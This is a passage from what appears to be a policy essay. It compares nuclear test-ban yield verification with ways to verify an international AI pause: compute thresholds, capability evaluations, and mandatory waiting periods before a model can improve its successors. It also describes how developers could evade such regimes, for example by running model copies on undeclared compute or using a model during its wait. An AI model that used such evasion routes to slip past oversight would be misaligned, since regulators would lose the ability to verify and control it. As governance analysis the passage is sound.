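*b* is about 0.75, and *a* depends on the rock. The hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs more of the waves than the cooler rock beneath the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, so an explosion in Kazakhstan produced a stronger signal than an equal one in Nevada. If American analysts set *a* 0.35 too low, they would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.35 ÷ 0.75), or 2.9, and a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 440 kilotons.

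In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, and many seismologists disagreed. The two governments had foreseen some uncertainty and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. But that allowance was of little use while they disagreed about the formula.

They settled the matter by measuring on site. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site with a cable buried near the device. The scientists calculated the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. A new protocol in 1990 allowed such measurements whenever the planned yield exceeded 50 kilotons, a third of the limit. The treaty entered into force that December, 16 years after its signing.

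An AI treaty could copy the joint experiment. Each state would carry out a training run whose size both sides had confirmed, while the other estimated its FLOP from power readings and network taps. Comparing the estimate with the confirmed size would show how wrong such estimates could be before anyone based an accusation on them. The 50-kiloton rule is also useful because it required inspections of tests well below the forbidden level. The MIRI draft has a similar gap between monitoring, which starts at 10²² FLOP, and the ban at 10²⁴.

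The comparison with nuclear testing fails in other ways. Foreign instruments can detect a large underground explosion from across the world without the tester's cooperation, but they can't detect a training run at such distances. A kiloton is also a fixed amount of explosive energy, while the capability gained from each FLOP increases as methods improve. And a forbidden training run leaves a model that people can copy and keep using, whereas a nuclear test is over in an instant.

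Time may be the most serious difference between limiting nuclear tests and pausing AI. The United States and the Soviet Union said they would respect a 150-kiloton limit on underground tests from 1976, long before they could measure yields properly. They could tolerate the uncertainty because one test slightly over the limit changed little. States that fear a decisive lead within months could hardly spend 14 years arguing about how to interpret the measurements.

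### Compute to select, tests to decide

The obvious way to combine the triggers is to use compute to select whom inspectors examine and test results to determine what happens next. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a domestic version of this. Third parties would have to test models above a compute threshold for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei compares this to aircraft certification.

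This design gives sensible results for both example models if the examination threshold is low enough. With a threshold of 10²² FLOP, inspectors test both models, stop the attack model and allow the weather model, but with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP they test neither.

A combined rule can also miss more than either part would alone. Suppose 100 models a year have a forbidden skill, 90 of them exceed the compute threshold for examination, and the tests find the skill in 80% of those 90. Inspectors would catch 72 of the 100 models (80% of 90). A ban on everything above the threshold would stop all 90, along with every harmless model of that size. Testing every model would catch 80, but inspectors would have to find all the small ones.

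The number of tests is probably manageable. If each model takes two weeks to evaluate and 100 models a year cross the threshold, that is 200 weeks of work, or about a year's work for four teams. A threshold for examination is also easier to lower than a threshold for a ban when better training methods make it too loose. Lowering it means more developers must have their models tested, but those whose models are harmless lose weeks rather than whole projects.

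Critics can object that capability tests come too late, since the dangerous model already exists. Inspectors could instead test unfinished versions each time the training compute doubled. Going from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP takes between six and seven doublings. At two weeks per evaluation, that would add about three months to a run that 10,000 H100s can finish in three days. Evaluators would therefore need quick automatic tests during training and a full evaluation at the end, with the model locked in a secure data centre until that evaluation was finished. A dangerous skill that appeared in the last doubling would still exist before evaluators found it.

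A passing safety test also proves little if the evaluators failed to bring out the model's abilities, so a pause would probably rely on tests only below an absolute compute limit. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a similar approach for domestic policy, with a hard cap on a company's total compute for research and development, a rising tax below the cap, and a separate limit on individual training runs to make evasion harder. The hard cap and the limit on individual runs would address risks that might arrive suddenly, and the rising tax would address risks that grow more smoothly as models improve. A measured capability would trigger only a separate tax on deployment, intended to slow mass unemployment. This division makes sense because a late or mistaken test does less damage when it affects only a tax.

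Lifland supports giving governments the power to block models, but he thinks today's science of risk assessment makes contested judgement calls unavoidable. He would therefore rather pace AI by capping research compute than by blocking models that reach capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Aircraft certification is less encouraging than Amodei's comparison suggests, because aviation regulators can draw on decades of crashes and well-understood physics, while AI evaluators have neither.

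Anthropic's framework is meant to limit the disputes. In one version, the agency could act only on specified violations and would have to ask a court for any penalty or ban. One of those violations is an evaluator's finding that a deployed model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite its safeguards. No court has that kind of authority over both the United States and China, so a treaty would need a rule for what happens while evaluators disagree. If the model stays locked until they agree, one side can block the other's harmless work. If the owner may release it after a deadline, the owner can get it released by prolonging the dispute until then.

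### A compulsory wait

Amodei's "speed limit" on AI systems that improve their successors avoids some of these judgements by setting a waiting period. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists it among five principles for legislation. In the wording Lifland quotes, developers could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve later frontier models for "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially". A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially.

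The wait works as a rate trigger because it limits how many times a year one model can help build the next. Even if training takes no time, a 60-day wait allows at most about six such steps a year, and a 90-day wait allows four. The 14-day wait in Anthropic's voluntary experiment allows 26, so it would hardly restrict the company unless progress became extremely fast.

Lifland's group modelled the effect of a wait that started in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement, an assumption Lifland considers generous.

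| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians with high uncertainty. The delay grows over time because the wait applies to each new generation of models. Each generation adds less than the full 60 or 90 days, presumably because researchers can keep working with the previous model.

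Häggström finds the 14-day offer almost unbelievably small. He had compared the industry to a driver going 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After reading the new essay, he thought he should have written 85 instead of 50. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to a critical level. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, and the modelled delay is even shorter. Lifland is more positive, calling the commitment "non-negligible" and a useful chance to practise.

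Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also postponed some training. In Lifland's model, delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while research continues postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. Comparing this with the 14-day wait suggests that delays matter more when they keep new models out of research. Cutting the compute available for research may matter more than either kind of delay. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that a company with a tenth of the compute for experiments, automated researchers and final training runs would progress about six times more slowly, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8.

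Outsiders could check some parts of a waiting period quite easily. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that a developer file a hash of each checkpoint (a saved version of a model) with an auditor. The developer could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. Starting the wait at the filing is sensible because a developer who files late has to wait longer. Anthropic's 14 days run from the end of training, which is harder for outsiders to date when developers keep adjusting a model.

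The auditor would also need to decide which models the rule covers. A company could release many slightly improved models, none "significantly" better than the one before. Under annawang's version, a family of models becomes subject to the wait once any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait, so a series of small improvements can eventually trigger it. This is still a capability trigger and has the same measurement problems as any other, though an error delays the developer by only a few weeks.

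The hash doesn't show what anyone did with the model during the wait. An embedded evaluator could check usage logs to see which model answered researchers' requests. But safety testing includes giving a model difficult research tasks, and researchers can't easily forget a good idea they read in its answers. The company could also run a copy on machines the evaluator doesn't know about, which is the usual problem of undeclared compute on a smaller scale.

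States might accept weaker evidence of compliance with a short wait than with a ban, because cheating would be less tempting and less alarming. By Lifland's estimate, a country that secretly ignored a 14-day wait would gain a few weeks, well short of the six or seven months by which the United States is thought to lead China. But because the wait would delay progress so little, Häggström doesn't think it would help much. A nine-month wait, which the AI Futures Project has suggested for models used in AI research, would slow progress far more, but the parties would need much better evidence that nobody was cheating.
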